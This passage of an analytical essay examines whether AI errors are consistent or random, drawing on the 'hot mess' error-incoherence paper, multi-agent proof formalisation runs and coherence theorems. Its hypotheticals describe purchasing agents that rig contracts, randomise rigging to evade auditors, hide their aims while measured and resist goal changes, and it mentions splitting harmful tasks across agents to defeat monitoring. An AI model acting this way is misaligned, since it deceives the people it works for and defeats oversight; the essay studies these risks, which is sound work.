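The researchers' most robust finding is that error-incoherence, the share of variance in a model's errors, increases with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. They sorted the questions by average reasoning length or number of actions, divided them into equal groups and calculated each group's error-incoherence, which rose with length on GPQA, SWE-bench and the safety questions. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence on GPQA, although the larger ones were more accurate.

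On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. They also asked the safety questions without answer options. They couldn't calculate bias for these answers because there was no fixed target, but they measured variation by using a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The answers generally varied more when the reasoning was longer.

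Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. But failures on longer tasks were more often ones that another attempt might have avoided, and difficulty alone doesn't imply that. One commenter thought the finding was trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't have to mean that variance accounts for a larger share of the error. A model that can't do a task at all fails every time, which is pure bias.

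To control for difficulty, the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. They split the answers at the median length, and the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. This still doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes models inconsistent. Some questions may have one answer that takes a short argument and several that take a long one, so longer answers would vary more whichever model wrote them. A model may also reason for longer because it is unsure. When the researchers increased the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause of it.

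Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a series of actions unless something corrects them. This can't be the full explanation, because systematic errors build up too. Suppose each of *n* steps adds a random error with variance *σ*² and a fixed error *b*, always in the same direction. If the random errors are independent, then after *n* steps

Variance = *nσ*² and Bias² = *n*²*b*²

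The squared bias grows faster, so in this simple model longer tasks would have lower error-incoherence. Variance can become a larger share of the error only if the AI corrects its systematic errors or if one random mistake makes later ones worse. The second is plausible for an agent that builds on its own earlier work.

### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

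The error-incoherence score can rise while a model improves. On the hardest questions, both bias and variance fell as the models grew, but variance fell more slowly. For example, if squared bias drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error falls by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, but error-incoherence rises from 33% to 50%.

Other model families gave mixed results. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. RobertM notes that it fell for Gemma 3 on the other four groups of questions, and complains that the paper's abstract emphasises the results that fit its theory. RobertM originally claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but corrected this after David Johnston, who defended much of the paper in the comments, replied that the relationship was unclear. The researchers themselves call the relationship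 inconsistent in their blog post, which seems the fairest description. These results don't support the hypothesis that more intelligent models are generally less coherent, but they also give no reason to expect size alone to make errors consistent.

### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, a system whose state changes step by step according to rules, and very few possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM replies, quoting Claude Opus 4.5, that very few produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably creates systems that do. The theoretical argument therefore shows only that consistency takes effort. AI companies are working hard to get models to finish long tasks, although this work reduces total error and doesn't directly target the split between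 bias and variance.

To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a function. The function was a kind of bowl in four dimensions:

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

Here *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. A standard method called steepest descent generated 20,000 paths towards the bottom. Models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict the next step from the current position, writing out the numbers digit by digit. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, always continuing from the position its own earlier steps had reached, even if those steps were wrong.

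Larger models got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, and clearly not from aiming at a different point. Johnston sees the result as evidence that models learn the right target first, but leaves open how strong that evidence is.

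It is probably weak evidence. Every training path led towards the same point, so the models had little chance to learn a wrong goal. The models also always took the top-scoring token, so the variance reflects differences between starting points rather than the usual differences between repeated runs. Because the starting points lay around the bottom of the bowl, the errors of paths that stopped short on opposite sides could partly cancel out in the average, making the bias look smaller.

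### Averaging several answers

Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities from up to 32 answers at a time. If *V* is the variance of a single answer and *B*² its squared bias, averaging *E* independent answers gives

Error-incoherence = (*V* ÷ *E*) ÷ (*B*² + *V* ÷ *E*)

For example, if *B*² is 0.1 and *V* is 0.3, a single answer has a total error of 0.4 and an error-incoherence of 75%. Averaging eight answers lowers the total error to about 0.14 and the error-incoherence to 27%. In the experiment, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts.

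Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again. It can still compare several drafts before it acts. If agent A wrote eight justifications for each contract and sent the auditors the most typical one, it could avoid many of its random slips without changing its aim. Choosing the most typical draft wouldn't remove the bias from agent B's specifications, because all eight drafts would favour the supplier.

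### Bias without a wrong aim

A misaligned model usually has no reason to get a science question wrong. If it picks the same wrong answer 30 times, it probably doesn't know the right one. RobertM's distinction between ability and propensity (what a model tends to do) therefore applies to the benchmarks as well as to the imitation optimiser.

For example, most of GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours came from tasks it failed every time. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, its error-incoherence was at most about 17%. Most of its error was therefore bias, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 was trying to fail.

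The safety questions come closer to testing a model's aims, because they cover topics such as self-preservation and willingness to accept changes to its training objectives. However, they record only the model's self-reports.

Johnston argues that if the errors of very capable models turned out to be mostly variance, this would count against a view held by some people who write about AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky. They expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations more readily than the goals its developers intended. Such a model would be skilled but have the wrong aim, like the game-playing agent that ran past the moved coin. It would usually fail the same way each time, because it would know which action best served its aim. An agent that drew a new aim at random every day would be less of a threat, since it would keep abandoning what it had started.

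This reasoning is sensible, but it applies only to tasks where a wrong aim would matter. A purchasing task could be one, because an agent might gain something by steering a contract, but a chemistry quiz almost certainly isn't. RobertM adds that a model hiding its aims could look friendly but inconsistent while people were measuring it. Johnston replies that there are reasons to expect low variance from such a model, but calls the paper's evidence about much more capable AI "extremely weak".

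### Varied behaviour with a steady aim

An agent may also vary its behaviour on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy against a strong opponent is to choose at random. Another commenter points out that random play would count as noise under error-incoherence, however good it was. Johnston's argument already makes an exception for cases where randomising is at least as good as any fixed choice. GPQA isn't one of them, because an agent that has a best answer can't improve its expected score by guessing at random.

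Harmful plans are more likely to benefit from randomness. Suppose a more careful version of agent A rigs only one contract in five, chosen at random so that the auditors can't find a pattern. It does the right thing 80% of the time, measured against the managers' aim of getting the best value, so its error-incoherence is 80%. The agent looks like a hot mess by that score, even though every rigged contract serves the same aim.

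### Several kinds of failure in one number

Failures that look equally inconsistent can have different causes. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, lists three. A model may lose track of something important that it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may never have looked for information that it could have found with one question or search. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly, because training gave it the wrong values for that kind of situation.

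The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the measured error-incoherence, because the other two kinds of failure shouldn't become much more common as the context gets longer. It proposes to test this by restating the important information just before the decision and, separately, by giving the model an explicit chance to ask for more information. Any failures that persisted in both tests would count as problems with the model's values. The post reports no results from either test.

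The prediction fits SWE-bench better than GPQA. A software agent may read many files and forget an early instruction, but a GPQA question is short and contains everything the model is supposed to need. Error-incoherence also rose with length on GPQA, so if lost information is the cause there, the lost information must come from the models' own reasoning.

Problems with values could cause either bias or variance. A settled wrong value would normally cause bias, while two closely balanced values might cause variance, because the agent could favor one in one run and the other in the next.

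### Relative and absolute coherence

Part of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used for its measure. One author agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are related. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

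Whether a harmful plan succeeds could depend heavily on how the errors within a run relate to each other. Suppose an agent picks a supplier at random at the start of each contract and then rigs every stage for that supplier. Its errors would look inconsistent across runs because the supplier would vary. But within each run, all of its actions would serve one aim, and it would rig every contract successfully.

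Another commenter distinguished two kinds of coherence that people often confuse. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together. The commenter suggested that Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. In the same way, an infant uses its few possible actions fairly efficiently to get food and sleep, while an adult has many projects that don't fit together and misses many chances to combine them.

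On this view, the survey raters were judging something like relative coherence, and they may have been right that it often declines as capability grows, but an agent's power depends more on its absolute coherence. According to a reply in the same discussion, a more intelligent agent could defeat a better-organised but less intelligent one despite wasting more effort. Error-incoherence measures neither kind of coherence, because it compares the results of separate runs, not how the parts of an agent work together.

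### The two procurement agents

Error-incoherence would rank agents A and B in the wrong order if it were used to measure goals. Suppose the supplier they favour never offers the best value, and the target is the managers' aim, which is for the best bid to win. A always tries to make its favoured supplier win and succeeds in 60% of its runs. In the other 40% it fails and the best bid wins, so A meets the target in those runs, and its error-incoherence is 40%.

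A tester could score each type of B's work separately. B always slants the specification and always scores the bids fairly. All of its error comes from the specifications and repeats in every run, so its error-incoherence is zero. B looks perfectly coherent even though its aims conflict, because the measure doesn't compare its aim in one kind of work with its aim in another.

The experiments are more informative about execution. A second attempt was more likely to help mid-2025 models after they failed at a longer task than after they failed at a shorter one. This helps users who can check the result, but it also makes poor execution a weaker protection against harmful plans, at least for steps that an agent can practise, check or repeat without anyone noticing.

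The experiments leave the models' own goals largely unexamined. Each of the scored tasks came with a target, and the researchers measured how far the model fell short of it. They accept that their method needs well-defined targets and that researchers still have to find other ways to study hidden goals. They also suggest splitting bias further:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first part is the model's average departure from the objective it was trained on. The second is the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry it will come to dominate, because more capable models would reduce the variance and the first part but not the second. For example, if developers rewarded a purchasing agent for satisfying auditors, the agent might get better at writing convincing justifications,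 whether or not the contracts were good value.

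## Whether reliable execution requires coherent goals

Whether reliable execution requires coherent goals depends on how long an aim has to last for the work to succeed. An agent whose aims keep changing may fail at long work, because its later actions could undo its earlier ones. But this isn't always true, so low goal coherence doesn't guarantee low execution reliability, and agent B might do a big job dependably even if its aims don't agree with one another.

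### A step, a task and many tasks

An aim may last for a single step, such as adding up the scores for one bid, for a whole task, from when an agent gets its instructions until it hands over the result, or across many tasks, as a standing goal does. A lawyer who prosecutes in one trial and defends in the next has opposite aims in the two trials and can be very good at both, but would do badly after switching sides halfway through a trial.

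To do a task reliably, an agent therefore needs to keep the same aim throughout that task, but its aim can change from one task to the next.

How a company divides its work affects which changes of aim matter. If B handles a contract from start to finish, it slants the specification and then scores the bids fairly, so neither the managers nor the supplier can count on the outcome. If a person writes the specifications and B only scores the bids, every task B does goes well. B's aims are as inconsistent as before, but they no longer clash within a task.

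Clashing aims within a task probably reduce performance. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results.

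Conflict wasn't the only cause of the failures, because separate agents also have to pass on information that a single agent would already have. Blocking agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. Several agents with different aims are also only roughly comparable to one agent that disagrees with itself.

### An aim that lasts one step

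In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the division of work to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models failed to solve the puzzle in one go when it had more than five or six discs.

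Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a model, which received only the information it needed for that move. Ordinary software then passed the result to the next call. For every move, the software collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and a single wrong answer takes all the remaining votes, the right one wins with probability

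*P*(right answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

If each vote is right 95% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.015%. With a lead of six, the system would get through all 1,048,575 moves without an error about 98% of the time. The software also threw out badly formatted answers, since a formatting mistake can be a sign of faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that didn't reason before answering.

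No model had to pursue a goal for longer than one move, and the program that ordered the calls handled everything else. But the researchers had defined the steps in advance, and they leave open how a system could find a good way to divide up a task by itself, so their result concerns carrying out a plan and has little bearing on making one.

Voting, like the averaging of answers in Hägele and colleagues' experiment, removes only errors that differ from one attempt to the next. It can therefore correct for a model that abandons its aim in one attempt out of ten, but not for one that does so whenever it meets a certain kind of step, because the attempts will then all make the same wrong move.

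An overall aim can also be harmful even when no single agent's part in it looks harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the GTG-1002 case, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately split harmful tasks across a system of agents.

### Checking and redoing the work

Most work doesn't divide neatly into a million small steps, but developers can still make an agent more reliable without changing its standing goals. They can write the task goal in a file that the agent rereads, test each result, have the agent redo any step that fails, and ask other instances of the model to review the work. In a coding project at Anthropic, a loop kept starting new agent sessions in fresh containers. Agents claimed tasks by writing text files to a shared folder, so a new session could see which tasks other agents had already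 taken.

The arithmetic shows how much a checker can add. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the formula for a plan with many steps gives it a 7.7% chance of completing 50 steps. Now suppose a checker examines every step and the agent may redo a rejected step once. If *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the checker catches, the chance that a step still ends in failure is

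*f* = *e* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *e*]

The term 1 − *c* covers errors that the checker misses, and *c* × *e* covers errors that it catches but the agent then repeats. With an error rate of 5% and a checker that catches 90% of errors, the remaining error rate is 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.725%.

| Errors caught | Failure per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.625% | 26% |
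| 90% | 0.725% | 69.5% |
| All | 0.25% | 88% |

The agent is the same in every row. Without a checker, it would have to make about one-seventh as many errors to reach 69.5%.

These figures assume independent errors, so they are too high if the agent repeats its mistakes or a reviewer built on the same model misses them. False alarms also lower the success rate, because redoing a correct step gives the agent another chance to get it wrong. If the checker that catches 90% of errors also rejects 10% of correct steps, the success rate over 50 steps falls to about 55%.

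The agent becomes more reliable only at what the checker tests. If the company's software checks that a specification is complete and legal, more of B's specifications will be complete and legal, but they may be just as slanted as before.

Inconsistent aims can make a review more useful. B is honest about slanted specifications when it audits them, so the company could have one copy of B write the specifications and another audit them, and the second copy would report the slanted wording. If B favored the supplier in every context, the second copy would have a reason to approve that wording.

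### Teams of agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is a well-documented example of large-scale checking. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every logical step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, nearly all of which the final proof used.

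Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to switching to a platform from which the agents could learn what to do next.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes that platform, which stores every theorem's statement separately from its proof. Nobody can change a statement after it is published. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly may prove it by assuming certain smaller statements, which then become tasks for other agents. A graph records which statements depend on which. An agent could prove an open statement and move on without having to remember the rest of the project.

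Lean checked the proofs, but agents could still waste days trying to prove something false, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, gives an example from the last day. One agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. People occasionally set priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Because the platform had checked each proof separately, the team afterwards recompiled all 29,511 theorems elsewhere and ran two outside checking tools on them.

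Nobody measured these agents' standing goals, so the run doesn't show that agents with incoherent goals can do such work. The agents clearly shared a task goal, and one called the finished theorem "the campaign's goal" in its reasoning. But the method didn't depend on what they would aim for in a different task. The failed attempts suggest that a shared goal wasn't enough without a good record of the work.

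Anthropic repeated the experiment with one lead agent and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), they finished in 28.7 hours. This time they had no specialised platform and no researcher directing them, but they did receive 47 lemmas from the first run. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, a grader that checked each submission, and an ordinary database where they claimed tasks and shared notes. The surrounding software also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. It is unclear whether the lead would have given up without them.

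The agents were following a known proof, so the result is less relevant to work that requires new ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement.

Another project ran into more unexpected problems. Over 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents in formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the project had to resolve. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that in one case a published argument had a flaw and the formal proof took an alternative route. However, Axiom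 gave the agents a plan at the start, and its staff may have done much to keep the project on course.

### The case that hard tasks need robust goals

Gillen and Barnett, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2024 that any AI able to do large-scale new science would have to pursue goals robustly. Several of their premises support coherence within a task, but few support it across tasks.

They point out that curing cancer would take years, and that much of the work would have to happen in order because later experiments depend on earlier discoveries. Very few of the possible sequences of actions would succeed. Nobody knows the steps, so people can specify the task only by its outcome. The work would also present new and varied obstacles. These features are a good reason to expect a steady aim within the project, because there might never be a cure if half of the experiments served some other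 purpose. But the same features give no reason to think the AI would want to cure anything in its next project.

Their next premise is that the AI must choose its actions by their consequences. It can't memorise a response to every obstacle, so it has to work out new strategies as it goes and recognise which ones lead to the outcome. They express this with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world and *g* the AI's internal representation of its goal. For a goal that concerns only outcomes,

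*MI*(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a small number. Once we know how things turned out, knowing which actions the AI took adds almost nothing to our knowledge of whether it met the goal. The condition says nothing about how long the AI keeps *g*. An AI could meet it with one goal while developing a drug and with a completely different goal while designing a rocket. Gillen and Barnett also accept that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that an AI may have constraints on how it pursues an outcome.

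They add that the AI would have to learn new facts and skills, often choosing for itself what to learn. If anything, this makes stable goals less likely, because they warn that an AI's goals may change as it learns. In one of their examples, an AI takes its goal from the description of each puzzle it receives, so its goal changes with every task, but it can still solve the puzzles. They worry that during a longer job it might come across text that resembles a puzzle description and adopt a new goal by accident. They think the AI would then most likely break down and be neither capable nor dangerous. The example fits the distinction between tasks, since changing goals between puzzles is harmless but doing so during a long job probably ruins it.

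Another premise is that developers can't specify an AI's goals precisely by rewarding and correcting its behaviour. An AI trained to run a factory, for example, might come to value influence over the employees for its own sake. This is a reason to expect unintended goals, but it doesn't show that reliable work requires them, or that they would be consistent with one another.

Gillen and Barnett give one argument that goals would be stable across tasks. They expect a very capable AI to prevent changes to its ultimate goals, because a change would not serve its current goals. This is plausible for an AI that already cares about what happens after its current task. An agent with just a task goal has a reason to protect that goal only until the task is done.

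They argue convincingly that a hard task requires a steady aim, but this doesn't show that the same aim must carry over to other tasks. It is less clear that the AI itself must store some description of the outcome, as they also argue. In the Fermat project, a shared graph stored much of that description, although the agents still needed good judgment to divide a theorem into useful parts.

An agent can still get this kind of help when its work is new. Anthropic reports that Claude appears to test its hypotheses with partly formalised proofs when it works on new mathematical results. But biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Where nobody can check the steps, more depends on how well the agent itself keeps to the goal.

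### Where outside checks are weak

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent tells one supplier what a competitor has bid, no checker can take the information back. Suppose that 20 of the 50 steps in a plan can't be undone or checked beforehand. Even if a checker catches 90% of errors in the other 30, the chance of success falls from 69.5% to about 29%. A reviewer can sometimes read a draft before the agent sends it, but can't always predict how people will react.

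Other goals are hard to test. Anthropic advises that long-running scientific work currently depends on the agent having a way to know whether it is making progress, such as a set of tests or an existing program to compare its results with. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were judged faithful to the original mathematics. On their platform, people check the main theorem, its definitions and the major milestones. To help them, an agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, which a person compares with the source.

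An AI agent that manages procurement can't use a checker to find out whether a contract will prove good value over ten years. A checker can confirm that the scores add up, but the agent still has to judge how much weight to give a supplier's reputation. Its judgment may be excellent and still serve the wrong aim, so the quality of the result depends on which aim the agent has when it decides.

The distinction between one task and many also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a company tells an agent to run all its purchasing for five years, the agent may do nothing else. To do the job well, it would need an aim that lasts for thousands of contracts, much like a standing goal. Gillen and Barnett's argument is strongest here because they have projects of this length in mind.

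Even then, how easily managers can change the goal depends on where the company keeps it. If the company splits the five years into short sessions that all read the same instructions, managers can change the goal by editing a file. If a single agent carries its history forward, new instructions may not be enough. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, some models kept maximising profits after new instructions told them to cut emissions.

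## Whether better execution makes goals more coherent

Agents can do reliable work without coherent standing goals, but trying to make them reliable might still give them such goals. According to an old argument that draws on economics, inconsistent preferences waste resources, so very capable agents will have consistent ones. A newer argument is that developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing long tasks, and an agent that keeps changing its aim rarely finishes them.

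### The money pump

Suppose a purchasing agent prefers printer B to printer A, C to B, and A to C. It will pay $10 to swap any printer for one it prefers. It starts with printer A and $1,000, and a trader offers it one swap after another.

| Trade | Printer | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $1,000 |
| Swap A for B | B | $990 |
| Swap B for C | C | $980 |
| Swap C for A | A | $970 |

The agent has paid $30 for the printer it already had. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds the agent has $10 left. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the condition that the victim knows in advance which choices it will face, so that the loss can only be due to its preferences and not to ignorance.

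Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a case with no obvious cycle in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. This happened because she gave four apples for each orange she got, then traded oranges away for two or three apples each. Her strategy is "dominated", which means another available strategy, here not trading, is better in some way she cares about and worse in none.

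### From a theorem to a prediction about AI

The printer example counts only against cycles. The claim that capable agents will maximise utility is much stronger, and its supporters usually rely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem uses four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

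| Axiom | What it requires for any lotteries X, Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when Z fills the remaining probability in both cases |
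| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected utility is

*EU* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *u*(*x*ᵢ)

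Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to an excellent contract, 6 to an adequate one and 0 to none. A gamble with a 70% chance of the excellent contract, and no contract otherwise, has an expected utility of 7, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed adequate contract. If the chance falls to 50%, the gamble's expected utility is 5, so the agent takes the adequate contract.

The theorem doesn't specify what the agent values, and it doesn't involve traders or losses. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, connected it to them. In a 2008 talk, reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would want to clarify their goals. For example, a system that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters when it can't play both, and a utility function settles such conflicts. Omohundro also argued that a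 system can always represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. An AI that could improve itself would presumably remove them.

In Yudkowsky's version, even a very advanced AI may have some inconsistencies, because perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if people can't catch it wasting anything, they may do best to treat it as if it had consistent preferences.

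*AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* correctly objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a utility maximiser. The theorem describes agents that already satisfy the axioms, so we need a separate reason to expect other agents to start satisfying them.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that calling an agent a utility maximiser predicts nothing about what it will do. For example, a robot that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for making exactly those twitches in exactly those situations and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same construction in their proof that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's aims.

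The objection also applies to the money pump. The purchasing agent might value having printer B on Monday, C on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and think $30 a fair price for the sequence. Similarly, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started without having been cheated.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agrees with Shah but thinks the issue is more complex than Shah suggests. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour.

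Grace (2021) tries to supply the connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Shah showed that consistency doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but Grace points out that it could still make some behaviour much more likely. Grace also argues that whether an agent is consistent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

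In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more to add morning classes, and later saves $1 by limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 bought. These choices would be coherent if the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. If it instead wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to become more consistent. Its developers and users have the same reason to change it, and a more consistent assistant may replace it in the market.

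Grace expects such changes to be small and ordinary. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to come to care intensely about one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push harder towards what it already wanted. This seems right for an agent with such preferences, though it assumes that the agent or its developers notice the inconsistency and can correct it.

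Another answer restricts what the agent can care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a simplified world in which each action has one certain result, and considers only values about the state of the world at a final time. An agent with such values can't justify a circular series of trades by saying that it valued the trades themselves. But the restriction is an assumption about the agent that consistency alone doesn't justify. Other defenders say that training justifies it, because developers grade AI systems on results and a system that wasted resources on circular trades would get poor grades. This is compatible with Shah's later position, which is that people may well build goal-directed AI, but that the case for expecting it has to come from somewhere other than the theorem.

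### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step. Many writers on AI risk had claimed that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. Some don't mention dominated strategies at all. Dutch book arguments, which construct bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

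Thornley's main example is an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Most people are indifferent between two pots that each hold $10, and would prefer either one if it held an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. They have a "preferential gap" between the two rather than indifference, since an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. The completeness axiom forbids such gaps.

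A trader might seem able to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent owns the egg and the trader offers the album in exchange. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and $1. The agent has no preference between those either, so it may accept again, leaving it with the egg and one dollar less than it started with.

Thornley's agent avoids the money pump with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the policy protects against every money pump of this kind and never requires the agent to act against its preferences. To prove this, Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences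 are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

A critic in the comments replied with a small theorem that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the result but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than satisfying the four axioms. The critic conceded that no theorem fits Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but thought the definition odd. Much of their disagreement was about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left out an assumption.

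Another reply is that the choices of Thornley's agent could look perfectly consistent to an observer within each run but differ between runs. If the agent swaps the egg for the album and then refuses to swap back at a loss, the observer might conclude that it values the album at least as much as the egg. In another run it might keep the egg and seem to have the opposite preference.

Thornley's result is less reassuring about the danger of AI agents than it may sound. An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't maximise expected utility, but its aims don't defeat one another. If it had no preference between two ways of steering contracts to its favoured supplier, it could pick either and carry it out as effectively as an agent with complete preferences. Goal coherence requires less than the four axioms do, so an agent can violate the axioms without having agent B's problem.

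### When inconsistency costs something

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid every kind of exploitation, even in theory. A money pump that nobody operates does the agent no harm. To operate one, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods involved. A person with those advantages could often do just as well with lies or threats, which also work on agents whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

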